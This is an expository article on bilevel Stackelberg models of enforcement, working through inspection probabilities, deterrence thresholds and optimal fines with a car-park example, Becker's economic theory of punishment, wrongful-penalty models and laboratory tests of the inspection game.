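# Bilevel Stackelberg Models of Enforcement with Fines

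## The enforcement problem as a two-level decision

A bilevel Stackelberg model of enforcement is a mathematical model of a regulator and the people it regulates. The regulator announces how often it will inspect and how large the fine is, and the people then decide whether to break the rule. Their decisions affect what the regulator achieves, so it has to work them out before making its own. Researchers have built such models for parking, fare inspection on public transport, water-quality rules and audits of false reports. Most of these models draw partly on Gary Becker's 1968 theory, in which a would-be offender weighs the gain from an offence against the likely punishment.

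A regulator has too few inspectors to cover every site, so it has to choose where to send them. New York City issued over 15 million parking tickets in 2022, worth more than $1 billion (Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone, *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games*, 2024), but no city can post an inspector at every kerb. In some versions of the problem, a computer can find the best choice quickly even for thousands of sites, while in others no known method stays fast as the number of sites grows. Which version a regulator faces depends on details of how people respond that can seem minor at first.

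### Leader and followers

In a simple example, a regulator runs several car parks that require a permit and employs one inspector. Each morning the inspector goes to one car park, picked at random with probabilities that the regulator has published. The many drivers who use the car parks know these probabilities and the fine, but not where the inspector is that day. Each driver either buys a permit or parks without one and risks the fine.

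The regulator is the *leader*, which commits to a policy first, where everyone can observe it. Each driver is a *follower*, who sees the policy and then makes the most profitable choice under it. That choice is the follower's *best response*.

This kind of game goes back to the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 took an older model of two competing firms and let one anticipate the other's reaction. Salas (2024), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, works through the textbook case, in which the firms have equal costs and the price falls linearly with total output. Compared with the older model, the leader's profit is an eighth higher and the follower's is about 44 per cent lower.

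To commit, the regulator must not only announce an inspection rate first but also be able to keep inspecting at that rate, even on days when it sees no point in doing so. Suppose it announces a rate so high that every driver buys a permit. The inspector then finds nobody to fine, and a regulator short of money would want to stop inspecting. If the drivers suspect that this will happen, they stop buying permits.

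The regulator commits to inspection probabilities rather than to a fixed place. If the inspector stood at the same car park every day, drivers elsewhere could park without a permit at no risk.

### When a driver violates

Let *d* be a driver's gain from violating (the price of the permit, say), *k* the fine, and *s* the probability that the inspector is at that driver's car park. Complying counts as zero. With probability 1 − *s* the inspector is somewhere else and the driver gains *d*. With probability *s* the inspector is at the entrance, turns the car away and issues the fine, so the driver loses *k* and gains nothing. On average, violating brings the driver

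(1 − *s*)*d* − *sk*.

The driver violates if this is positive. Multiplying out gives *d* − *sd* − *sk* > 0, or *d* > *s*(*d* + *k*), and therefore

*s* < *d*/(*d* + *k*).

The fraction on the right is the *deterrence threshold*, the inspection probability at which the driver is indifferent between complying and violating. The driver violates below it and complies above it. At the threshold, either choice is a best response, so the modeller needs a tie-breaking rule.

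With a gain of 30 and a fine of 20, the threshold is 30/50, or 0.6. At that rate the driver goes uncaught four days in ten, for an average gain of 0.4 × 30 = 12 a day. The *expected fine*, the probability of getting caught times the fine, is 0.6 × 20, which is also 12.

All of this assumes that an inspector on the spot stops the violation as well as punishing it. This holds in Jalota and colleagues' example of queue-jumping at mini-bus stands, where a police officer who is present keeps violators from getting to the front. An officer on an ordinary parking patrol arrives after the driver has parked and benefited, and can only write a ticket. The average return from violating is then *d* − *sk*, and the threshold becomes *d*/*k*. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the same ratio of gain to penalty as the inspection rate at which a citizen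 is indifferent between committing a crime and not. Jalota and colleagues cover both cases with one extra parameter, β, the probability that an inspector who is present prevents the violation. The threshold is then *d*/(β*d* + *k*), with β = 1 at the mini-bus stand and β = 0 for the parking patrol.

The choice of formula determines whether inspection can deter every driver. The fraction *d*/(*d* + *k*) is below 1 for any fine above zero, so a high enough inspection rate will deter anybody. But *d*/*k* is greater than 1 whenever the gain exceeds the fine. Under that formula, a driver with a gain of 30 and a fine of 20 has a threshold of 1.5, which no inspection rate can reach. That driver parks without a permit even when a ticket is certain, treating the fine as a price.

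The derivation also assumes that people know the inspection probability and the fine, weigh both against the gain in the same currency, and care only about average outcomes, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 200 is exactly as bad to them as a certain loss of 20. A *deterrence-aware population* consists of many small followers who reason this way. Field studies would have to test whether real drivers do.

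Drivers can have different gains, and followers with the same gain form a *type*. At the mini-bus stand, Jalota and colleagues compute the gain as the minutes saved times the value a person puts on a minute, so people in the same queue can belong to different types. Each type has its own threshold. With a fine of 20, people who gain 30 have a threshold of 0.6 and people who gain 10 have a threshold of one third, so an inspection rate of 0.5 deters only the second group.

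### Three car parks

A small example illustrates most of the difficulty. The fine is 20 at every car park. One inspector stands at the entrance of one car park all day, which prevents violations there. Each car park has a single type of driver, and each violation does one unit of harm.

| Car park | Drivers | Gain from violating | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 0.6 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 0.5 |
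| C | 70 | 20 | 0.5 |

The inspector is at A, B and C with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. One person can be in only one place at a time, so *a* + *b* + *c* is at most 1. The three thresholds add up to 1.6, so the regulator cannot deter everybody and has to decide whom to leave undeterred.

Now let *u*, *v* and *w* be the shares of drivers at A, B and C who violate. These are the drivers' choices: *u* is 1 if *a* is below 0.6 and 0 if *a* is above it, and *v* and *w* switch in the same way at 0.5. What the regulator should do depends on what it wants. Under the *revenue objective* it maximises the fines it collects, on average per day:

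20 × (100*au* + 80*bv* + 70*cw*).

Under the *harm objective* it maximises the harm it prevents, which comes to the same thing as minimising the harm that still gets done:

100(1 − *a*)*u* + 80(1 − *b*)*v* + 70(1 − *c*)*w*.

The factor 1 − *a* is there because no violation succeeds at A on the days when the inspector is present.

Jalota and colleagues think the revenue objective resembles practice, though it may seem odd for a public body. They point to police who set speed traps where drivers tend to speed, even though other places see more accidents. The regulator decides how to count harm. At the mini-bus stand, it could count the extra minutes that honest passengers wait, or give those minutes more weight if it cares especially about those passengers.

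Two simple policies illustrate the conflict between raising revenue and securing compliance. If the inspector divides the days evenly among the car parks, each has an inspection probability of one third. This is below every threshold, so all 250 drivers violate, and the regulator collects about 1,667 a day and prevents about 83 of 250 units of harm. If the inspector is always at A, all 100 drivers there comply. The other 150 violate but are never inspected, so the regulator collects nothing and prevents 100 units of harm. A regulator seeking revenue therefore prefers the even split, and one seeking compliance prefers to keep the inspector at A, although neither policy is the best available for its purpose.

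The difficulty is that both objectives, fine revenue and harm prevented, jump at the thresholds. As *a* rises from zero towards 0.6, the fines from car park A rise steadily to almost 1,200 a day. Just above 0.6 they drop to zero, because nobody there violates any more. The harm prevented at A rises to almost 60 units over the same range, then jumps to 100 at the threshold.

### The general form

The car parks are a case of a *bilevel program*, an optimisation problem that has another optimisation problem among its constraints. In symbols:

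maximise *F*(*x*, *y*) over *x* in *X*,
subject to *y* in *S*(*x*),
where *S*(*x*) is the set of all *y* in *K*(*x*) that make *f*(*x*, *y*) as large as possible.

The leader picks a policy *x* from the set *X* of available policies. The follower sees *x* and picks an action *y* from *K*(*x*), the set of actions still possible under that policy. The follower chooses *y* to maximise *f*, and the actions that do so form the best-response set *S*(*x*). The leader chooses *x* to maximise *F*, which depends on both *x* and *y*. Salas minimises instead, which only changes the signs. The leader's problem is the upper level and the follower's is the lower level.

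For the car parks, *x* is the list of inspection probabilities (*a*, *b*, *c*), and *X* contains every list that one inspector can carry out. The response *y* is the list of shares (*u*, *v*, *w*), each between 0 and 1 whatever the regulator does. There are 250 followers rather than one, but each driver's payoff is (1 − *s*)*d* − *sk* from above, and *F* is either the revenue or the harm prevented. An ordinary constraint, such as having only one inspector, directly limits what the regulator can do. The constraint on *y* instead requires the drivers' behaviour to be optimal *for the drivers*, and the regulator can influence *y* only by changing *x*.

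Salas offers several interpretations of a bilevel program, and one suits enforcement well. It treats the lower level as the leader's forecast of how people will react, rather than as a game between two parties who study each other, so the whole program is the leader's problem alone. A regulator that knows only roughly what drivers gain from breaking the rules can still write down a lower level, but the accuracy of its forecast will limit how well its policy works.

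### A population instead of an attacker

Many Stackelberg models of inspection come from security, where the follower is a single adversary. In the basic version that Salas describes, a defender can guard one of several objects each day. An attacker watches for many days, learns the probability that each object is guarded, and then attacks one. If the defender is guarding that object, the defender gains its value and the attacker loses the same amount. Otherwise, the attacker gains that value and the defender loses it. Researchers have applied more complex versions to airport checkpoints and ports.

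The attacker chooses which object to strike, while a driver's car park is already given and the driver chooses only whether to violate there. Jalota and colleagues present this as one of the main differences between their model and earlier security games. Because the attacker strikes only one object, the defender's result depends on the object that looks best to the attacker, and guarding it more may only send the attacker to the next one. Drivers don't move between car parks, so more inspection at A affects a driver at B only by using up the inspector's time, and the regulator adds up the results from all three car parks.

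Fines are the other way enforcement differs from the basic security game. In that game, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the defender never wants an attack on an unguarded object. But a regulator that keeps the fines can prefer a driver who violates to one who complies.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), a study of one auditor facing many different agents, notes that the leader's best commitment is hard to compute in general even with two followers. A population of followers is therefore not necessarily easier to handle than one adversary. The drivers are an easier case because no driver's decision depends on what the others do. The lower level splits into 250 separate calculations, and each driver needs only a threshold to decide.

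### Easy problems and hard ones

A *linear program* is the problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. A linear function multiplies each unknown by a fixed number and adds up the results, as in 3*a* + 2*b*. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The car-park problem, as written above, is not a linear program because its objectives contain products of unknowns, such as *a* times *u*, and *u* itself jumps from 1 to 0.

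*NP-hard* problems are at the other end. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, however long it takes to find that evidence. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is simple, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for all of them. No such method exists unless P = NP, where P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. Mathematicians have not settled whether P = NP. Fortnow believes that the two classes differ and does not expect to live to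 see a proof.

NP-hardness describes the worst cases as problems grow. Anyone can solve the three car parks with pencil and paper, and Fortnow allows that software may work well on the cases people care about even if P and NP differ. But a regulator with thousands of sites has reason to examine the structure of its problem before trusting a general method. Salas proves that bilevel programs are NP-hard even when every function in both levels is linear, so if an enforcement problem is easy, that is due to something particular about the regulator's objective or how its followers respond.

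## Becker's theory of fines from 1968

The regulator of the three car parks took the fine of 20 as given and chose only where to send its inspector. In *Crime and punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1968) treated the punishment as a choice too. The public decides how much to spend on police and courts, which affects an offender's chance of getting caught and convicted, and it also decides the size and form of the punishment. According to *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), economists had mostly ignored the subject since Jeremy Bentham wrote about it in 1789. Bentham already had a rule for how large a fine should be when some offenders escape, and Becker added the question of how hard the state should look for offenders.

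In Polinsky and Shavell's version, a person gains *d* from violating, and with probability *p* the state detects the violation and charges a fine *k*. Detection doesn't stop the violation, as with a parking patrol that only writes tickets, so the person violates if *d* > *pk*. This inequality solves the lower level of the bilevel program. The state can substitute it into its own objective, which leaves an ordinary single-level optimisation problem.

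The objective is social welfare. Each violation adds the violator's gain and subtracts the harm *h* to others, and the state also spends *e* on enforcement:

welfare = the sum of (*d* − *h*) over everyone with *d* > *pk*, minus *e*.

The fines don't appear because they only move money from one person to another.

### The fine when the chance of detection is fixed

Suppose first that the state cannot change *p*. The sum is then largest when it includes everyone whose gain exceeds the harm and nobody else. That happens when the expected fine equals the harm, *pk* = *h*, which gives

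*k* = *h*/*p*.

*Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of a violation that causes $1,000 of harm and has a 25 per cent chance of detection, for which the right fine is $4,000. With a lower fine, some people would commit the violation even though their gain is smaller than the harm, while a higher fine would deter some people whose gain exceeds the harm.

The formula changes a little if the inspector also prevents the violation, as at the three car parks. The harm then occurs only on the days without an inspector, so the expected fine *sk* should equal (1 − *s*)*h*. If each violation does harm worth 25 and the inspector splits the days evenly, *s* is one third at each car park and the fine should be 50. Drivers at A, who gain 30, then park without a permit, while drivers at B and C, who gain 20, buy one.

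On this theory it is good that the drivers at A violate, since they gain more than others lose. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, questioned whether society should count an offender's illicit gains as its own. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if society doesn't count them, it will want more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. The harm objective from the car parks also leaves out the drivers' gains, which affects the size of the fine.

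### The case for the highest possible fine

Suppose the state can also choose its spending *e*, and that spending more raises *p*. If it raises the fine from $4,000 to $10,000 and cuts the chance of detection from 25 to 10 per cent, the expected fine is still $1,000, so the same people violate, but the state needs far fewer inspectors. It can keep saving money this way until the fine reaches the highest possible level, which Polinsky and Shavell take to be everything the offender owns.

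Becker suggested this argument but did not formally consider an upper limit on fines, and much of his analysis presumes that the best fine lies below such a limit. Other economists, including Polinsky and Shavell, stated explicitly in 1979 that the best fine is the maximum possible. This conclusion requires that detection costs money, that fines cost nothing to impose, and that people care only about the expected fine.

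Even with the fine at its maximum, the state should keep the expected fine below the harm. Suppose 10,000 people could gain from a violation, with gains spread evenly between zero and $2,000, and each violation does $1,000 of harm. If the state cuts detection so that the expected fine drops from $1,000 to $990, another 50 people violate. Each of them gains almost as much as the harm, so the loss to society averages only $5 per person, or $250 in all. A $100 cut adds 500 violators at an average loss of $50, or $25,000 in all. The loss grows with the square of the cut, while the savings on inspectors grow roughly in proportion to it, so a small enough cut always saves more than it loses. If each dollar off the expected fine saved $100 of enforcement spending, the best expected fine would be $980.

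In general, with *K* for the highest possible fine, the best level of spending satisfies

(*h* − *pK*) × (extra people deterred per extra dollar of spending) = 1.

The right-hand side is the dollar spent. Since it is positive, *h* must exceed *pK*, so some people commit violations even though their gain is smaller than the harm.

Actual fines are far below the maximum. Polinsky and Shavell noted in 2005 that most parking fines were below $50, and thought that authorities could double them and save substantially on enforcement without reducing deterrence. They also doubted that existing deterrence was high enough. For drunk driving, they cited an estimate that the expected fine was about $13 and the expected harm $48, in 1986 dollars.

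### The car parks with a higher fine

At the car parks the number of inspectors is fixed at one, so a higher fine cannot save on wages. It makes the inspector's time go further instead. The deterrence threshold *d*/(*d* + *k*) falls as *k* rises, and one inspector can deter everyone once the three thresholds add up to less than 1. They add up to exactly 1 when

30/(30 + *k*) + 20/(20 + *k*) + 20/(20 + *k*) = 1.

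Clearing the fractions gives *k*² − 20*k* − 1,200 = 0, and the positive solution is about 46.

| Fine | Threshold at A | Threshold at B and at C | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| 46 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

With any fine above about 46, all 250 drivers buy permits. At a fine of 100, the inspector needs to work only slightly more than every other day, which restores Becker's saving on enforcement. For a patrol that only writes tickets, the thresholds are 30/*k*, 20/*k* and 20/*k*, and the fine would have to exceed 70 for all drivers to buy permits.

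Jalota and colleagues prove the general version in an appendix. If the law allows any fine within some range, the highest one is optimal whether the regulator wants to prevent harm or raise revenue. For harm, the proof starts with any inspection plan and raises the fine while keeping the plan fixed. Every threshold falls, so each site either stays as it was or switches from violation to compliance. The plan therefore prevents at least as much harm as before, and the best plan for the higher fine does at least as well as that.

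The result is less obvious for revenue, because a higher fine deters people who would have paid it. A regulator that maximizes revenue inspects each site only up to the threshold, on the assumption that indifferent drivers still violate. Its revenue per driver is then the threshold times the fine, or *dk*/(*d* + *k*), which rises with *k*. At A it is 12 a day when the fine is 20 and about 23 when the fine is 100, and it approaches 30, the driver's whole gain, as the fine grows without limit. A higher fine also frees inspection time, which the regulator can use at the next most crowded site. Jalota and colleagues differentiate total revenue with respect to the fine and find that the derivative is never negative. They extend both results to fines that differ from site to site.

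Setting the fine at its maximum seems to conflict with *h*/*p*, which is usually well below the maximum when detection is fixed. The results differ because Polinsky and Shavell count the violator's gain and Jalota and colleagues don't. For a regulator that ignores drivers' gains, no amount of deterrence is too much, so it has no reason to keep the fine below the maximum.

The result simplifies computation. With the fine fixed at the legal maximum, the thresholds are known numbers, and the regulator only has to choose the inspection probabilities. If punishing people costs the regulator something, the maximum fine may not be optimal, and the regulator then has to solve the harder problem of choosing the fine and the inspection probabilities together.

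### Reasons for a lower fine

Few people would want a city to take a driver's house for parking without a permit, and economists have given several reasons why a smaller fine can be better.

The most obvious limit on a fine is what people can pay. If no driver can pay more than 40, the car-park thresholds still add up to about 1.1, and one inspector cannot deter everybody. The state can add a prison sentence, but prison is expensive for the state and harms the prisoner, so Polinsky and Shavell would use it only once the fine is as high as the offender can pay. The state can also get around the limit by punishing the risky act instead of the harm. In their example, a substandard chemical tank has a one-in-ten chance of a leak that would do $10 million of damage. A $1 million fine for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million fine for a leak would if the owner could pay it, and the owner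 may be able to pay only the smaller fine. A higher fine also gives people more reason to hide their assets, and checking their claims costs money, so the best fine is somewhat lower than it would be if the state could see everyone's wealth.

Risk aversion matters because a large, unlikely fine hurts people more than a small, likely one with the same average. Suppose a person has 100 and values money at its square root. A fine of 36 leaves 64 and lowers this value from 10 to 8, a loss of 2. A fine of 100 lowers it to zero, a loss of 10. A one-in-two chance of the small fine and a one-in-ten chance of the large one therefore deter equally well, because the average loss is 1 in each case. But the state collects an average of 18 per violator from the small fine and only 10 from the large one. Taxpayers make up the difference, so the small fine is better if this difference exceeds what the state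 saves by detecting fewer violators under the large one. Polinsky and Shavell show that this must happen if detection is cheap enough and people are not too poor. If detection is free, the state should catch everyone and charge a fine equal to the harm.

The cost of punishment can raise or lower the best fine. If the state spends *c* each time it imposes a fine, the violator should pay that too, so the best fine for harm *h* and a given probability of detection *p* rises to *h*/*p* + *c*. With a harm of $1,000, a 25 per cent chance of detection and a cost of $200, the best fine is $4,200. Polinsky and Shavell (1992), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, add that fixed costs, which don't depend on the number of offenders, have no direct effect on the fine.

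Because prison is costly, a shorter sentence can be better than a longer one. The first years may be the worst, because of the stigma and shock, and people discount distant years. Suppose ten years deter only one and a half times as much as five. A state that doubles the sentence from five years to ten can then cut the chance of detection by only a third without weakening deterrence, so the average time served per offender rises by a third. The longer sentence is a mistake if the extra prison costs exceed the savings on police.

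Maximum penalties create a different problem when an offender can choose between a smaller and a larger offence. If both carry the maximum penalty, someone who has already decided to commit the smaller offence faces no greater penalty for committing the larger one. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the victim. Giving the worse act a higher expected penalty is called *marginal deterrence*, a term that apparently goes back to Stigler.

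In a model with two harmful acts, the more harmful act carries the maximum fine, and the expected fine for the lesser act should be below the harm it does. If that expected fine starts out equal to the harm, lowering it slightly leads some people who would have complied to commit the lesser act, but their gains about equal the harm, so society loses almost nothing. Others commit the lesser act instead of the worse one, which benefits society because some of them had been doing more harm than they gained. Economists who modelled a range of acts in 1994 concluded that some very minor ones should be legal. The drawback is that low penalties for small offences also lead more people to commit them.

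A similar result follows when one patrol detects many offences at once. An officer by the road sees both littering and speeding, so the state cannot lower the chance of detecting litterers without also lowering it for dangerous drivers, whose fine may already be at the maximum. It therefore has to keep *p* high enough to deter dangerous drivers. At that *p*, a fine of *h*/*p* is enough for littering, and a higher fine would deter people whose gain exceeds the harm. Fines then rise with the harm until they reach the maximum, which looks much more like actual law than a maximum fine for every offence.

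### When innocent people pay

Inspectors also make mistakes. Let *ε*₁ be the probability that a detected violator gets off, and *ε*₂ the probability that someone who is checked but has complied gets a fine anyway. A person then violates if

*d* > (1 − *ε*₁ − *ε*₂)*pk*.

Failing to fine violators and fining people who complied both weaken deterrence. The first mistake lowers the expected fine for violating, and the second raises the expected fine for complying. If each happens a tenth of the time, people behave as if the fine were 20 per cent smaller.

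In the basic model, wrongful fines are not a reason to keep fines low. If the fine rises tenfold and the chance of a check falls to a tenth, an innocent person's expected loss stays the same and the state spends less on detection. Wrongful fines justify a lower fine only if something, such as risk aversion, makes one large wrongful fine worse than ten small ones. Because people who comply often far outnumber those who don't, Polinsky and Shavell think the reduction for risk aversion could be substantial.

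Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, include the harm of false accusation in their model. They study a firm, such as a lender, that scores applicants on features some of them can fake. The firm audits with probability *p*. An applicant caught faking ends up worse off by *Δ* than one who is accepted, counting the lost loan and any penalty. Applicants gain nothing by faking if *pΔ* is at least *D*, their advantage from faking when nobody checks. The firm can reach *pΔ* = *D* with many audits and a mild penalty or with few audits and a severe one.

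A share *q* of the applicants is qualified and honest, and an audit wrongly flags them with probability *αp*. Auditing costs *c* times *p*. Since *p* = *D*/*Δ*, the firm's payoff is

1 − (*qα* + *c*)*D*/*Δ*,

which always rises with *Δ*. The firm wants the most severe penalty allowed and as few audits as possible, because each audit costs money and may turn away a good applicant. It does not bear the harm to the person it wrongly accuses. A social planner does count that harm, and subtracts *κqα*(*D*/*Δ*)*φ*(*Δ*), where *φ*(*Δ*) is the harm to one falsely accused person and *κ* is the weight the planner gives it. Proposition G.1 states that if *φ* is strictly convex, meaning that each further increase in the penalty hurts more than the last, the planner's payoff has at most one peak between the mildest and the most severe penalty. If there is one, it satisfies

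*κqα*[*Δφ*′(*Δ*) − *φ*(*Δ*)] = *qα* + *c*.

For *φ*(*Δ*) = *Δ*²/2, the solution is *Δ* = √(2(*qα* + *c*)/(*κqα*)).

For example, if half the applicants are qualified, *α* = 0.2, *c* = 0.1 and *κ* = 1, the planner sets the penalty at *Δ* = 2. With *D* = 0.5, it audits 25 per cent of the time, while a firm allowed to set *Δ* as high as 10 does so and audits 5 per cent of the time. If the temptation to cheat is stronger, with *D* = 0.8, the planner audits 40 per cent of the time but keeps the penalty at 2, since *D* does not appear in the formula for *Δ*.

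The result depends on the convexity of *φ*. If a penalty twice as large did exactly twice the harm, the bracket in the condition would be zero, and the planner, like the firm, would choose the maximum. So anyone who uses the proposition to argue for milder penalties has to show that the harm of a wrongful penalty grows faster than the penalty itself. That seems plausible for people with little savings, but Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume it and do not measure it.

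In the car parks example, once everyone buys a permit, the only fines left are mistakes. Suppose the inspector wrongly fines one in every hundred permit holders checked. With just enough inspection to deter everybody, a fine of 50 leads to about 80 wrongful fines every 100 days, and a fine of 500 leads to about 11. The higher fine means far fewer people are wrongly fined, but each of them loses 500 instead of 50.

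### The standard of proof

A state can reduce mistakes by demanding stronger evidence. In *Modelling crime response to deterrence*, Nurhan and Short (2026) describe a legislator who sets the punishment and a judge who sets the standard of proof, the probability of guilt above which the court convicts. People commit a crime if their gain exceeds the punishment times the difference between an offender's chance of conviction and an innocent person's. This is the earlier condition with *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, except that the judge now influences the mistakes.

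The lower level no longer has a simple formula. The judge works out the probability of guilt from the evidence and from how common crime is, so the crime rate and convictions affect each other. Finding the crime rate means solving an equation that can have several solutions. Nurhan and Short argue that the lowest one would occur, because everyone whose choice depends on the outcome prefers it.

If the state only wants to minimise crime, the best punishment is again unlimited. Nurhan and Short therefore add a term for punishing innocent people, in which the punishment is raised to the power *n*. With *n* = 1, the term is proportional to the total punishment that innocent people suffer. No best policy exists in this seemingly natural case, because the state can always do better with a harsher punishment and a stricter standard of proof.

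A finite optimum requires *n* > 1/*r*, where *r* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the evidence against guilty and innocent people looks more alike. With *r* = 0.2, *n* has to exceed 5, because a stricter standard of proof protects the innocent much more than it helps the guilty. A standard strict enough to halve the rate of rightful convictions cuts wrongful ones by a factor of 32. The state can then double the punishment, keep deterrence about the same, and come out ahead unless doubling the punishment makes a wrongful conviction more than 32 times as bad. This condition is much stronger than the convexity in Proposition G.1, where a factor of four is already enough.

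In a numerical example with *n* = 6, the best policy is to convict when guilt is at least 56 per cent likely. The crime rate is then 20 per cent, compared with 25 per cent without punishment, and an innocent person has a 2 per cent chance of conviction. If the judge cared only about reducing crime and the punishment stayed the same, the threshold for conviction would drop to 19 per cent. Crime would fall by one percentage point, but an innocent person's chance of conviction would rise to 18 per cent. These numbers don't come from any real justice system, but they suggest that a small further reduction in crime can greatly increase the risk of convicting innocent people.

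Nurhan and Short then divide society into two groups that differ in how often the police investigate them or in how clearly the evidence separates guilty from innocent. Both groups face the same punishment and the same standard of proof. In their model, a policy is fair if innocent people in both groups have the same chance of conviction. For some combinations of groups, no policy is fair. When a fair policy exists, it generally doesn't minimise crime, whereas in an earlier model by Jung and colleagues the same policy achieves both goals. Nurhan and Short attribute the difference to that model's assumption that evidence is equally informative about both groups.

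The requirement can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. There is only one standard of proof, so equalising the two groups' rates of wrongful conviction moves both rates in the same direction, one further than the other. The legislator then also adjusts the punishment. Nurhan and Short compared the total wrongful punishment in each group with and without the requirement, for a range of weights on punishing the innocent. The requirement left both groups better off for some weights and both worse off for others. Along the boundary between these two regions, the best policy met the requirement even when it was not imposed.

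## Inspection games and the value of committing first

In Becker's theory, the state sets a probability of detection and people respond to it. But an inspector who has made no binding commitment can keep deciding whether to check, based on how many people are breaking the rule. This is called the *inspection game*, and a higher fine has a surprising effect in it.

### When neither side commits

Suppose a driver at car park A gains 30 by parking without a permit. The inspector only writes tickets, and the fine is now 50. Checking a car lowers the inspector's payoff by 2 because it takes time. An unpunished violation lowers it by 10, for example because permit holders complain, while a violation that ends in a ticket causes no loss beyond that of the check. The driver and the inspector choose at the same time.

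| | Inspector checks | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Driver violates | driver −20, inspector −2 | driver 30, inspector −10 |
| Driver complies | driver 0, inspector −2 | driver 0, inspector 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the driver always complies, the inspector stops checking. The driver then starts to violate, so the inspector starts checking again. The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which both choose at random and neither can do better by changing only their own probabilities.

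Let *s* be the probability of a check and *u* the probability that the driver violates, or the share of drivers who do. The driver is willing to choose at random only at the deterrence threshold, so *s* = 30/50 = 0.6. The inspector loses 2 by checking and 10*u* on average by staying away, so *u* = 0.2. In general, with gain *d*, fine *k*, inspection cost *c* and a reward *r* for catching a violator (here the 10 that the inspector avoids losing),

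*s* = *d*/*k* and *u* = *c*/*r*.

The fine does not appear in the formula for violations. If the fine doubles to 100, the inspection rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent, and 20 per cent of drivers still violate. With the higher fine and the old inspection rate, nobody would violate, so the inspector would cut inspections until some drivers were willing to violate again. A cheaper check would reduce violations. If a check cost 1 instead of 2, only 10 per cent of drivers would violate, and the inspection rate would stay the same.

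The political scientist George Tsebelis stated the conclusion in the title of a 1990 article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. He had earlier described the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating a game against an opponent as a decision one person makes alone. A driver who considers only how likely a ticket is makes this mistake, because the police adjust that likelihood in response to what drivers do.

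The article started a long dispute. Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom, in *Further Reflections on the Counterintuitive Results of Mixed Equilibria Games* (1991), thought that Tsebelis's main criticism of policy analysis still held after the commentaries on it. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, answered critics with two richer models, one in which each side lacks information about the other and one with more than two strategies. In both, a change in penalties again affected the police but not crime. All of this work still assumes that the inspector cannot commit.

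### Laboratory tests

The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the claim with 196 people at the University of Leipzig, in an experiment described in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009). Participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz, and the computer then made half of them inspectors for all 30 rounds. In each round, it formed new groups of two inspectors and two players who could steal from each other. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to check one player and received 10 if that player had stolen.

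The fine for a caught thief was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Rauhut and Junker raised it midway through the first experiment and lowered it midway through the second to separate the effect of the fine from the effect of practice. In equilibrium, the theft rate is 50 per cent (5/10) at both fines, and the inspection rate is 83 per cent (5/6) at the low fine and 20 per cent (5/25) at the high one. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

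| | Predicted | Fine raised midway | Fine lowered midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, fine of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, fine of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, fine of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, fine of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

A higher fine reduced inspection, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but by much less than predicted. It also reduced theft, although in equilibrium it should have no effect on theft. Rauhut and Junker attribute both results to people's limited strategic reasoning. Inspectors checked less often than the equilibrium rate at the low fine, which made theft profitable, and more often than that rate at the high fine, which made it unprofitable.

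To test this explanation, Rauhut and Junker simulated players who learned from experience how often the other side stole or inspected. When these players always chose the better option, theft and inspection rates averaged out at the equilibrium. When each decision was about half calculation and half random noise, the rates resembled those in the laboratory. This fit is weaker evidence than the experiment because, as Rauhut and Junker acknowledge, the results depend on the kind of noise they chose. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) also found that people learn slowly in such games.

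The equilibrium also implies that stronger incentives for inspectors should reduce crime without increasing inspection. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) tested this with 200 people. The stronger incentives did reduce theft, but they also increased inspection. In both studies, people responded to their own incentives as well as to their opponents'.

These inspectors could not announce an inspection rate, and regrouping after every round kept them from building a reputation with particular players. The experiments therefore show that fines can deter some theft even without commitment, but they don't measure what commitment would add.

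### Learning by imitation

When players copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating an equilibrium, crime and inspection rates cycle. More crime attracts more inspection, which reduces crime, and then inspection falls again. In a very large population, the crime rate still averages *c*/*r* over a full cycle, whatever the fine. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* examines what happens when the population is small enough for chance to matter. Eventually one of the two behaviours dies out among citizens and one among inspectors, and neither returns because there is nobody left to copy it from.

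The main simulations had 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. At the start, half the citizens were committing crimes and half the inspectors were inspecting. Across 100,000 runs for each combination of gain and fine, crime almost always died out when the fine was either very large or barely above the gain. It died out least often with medium fines. With a very large fine, the crime rate falls so close to zero in each cycle that chance can eliminate crime entirely. With a small fine, so many inspectors are active at the peak that inspecting can become universal, after which crime is no longer worthwhile.

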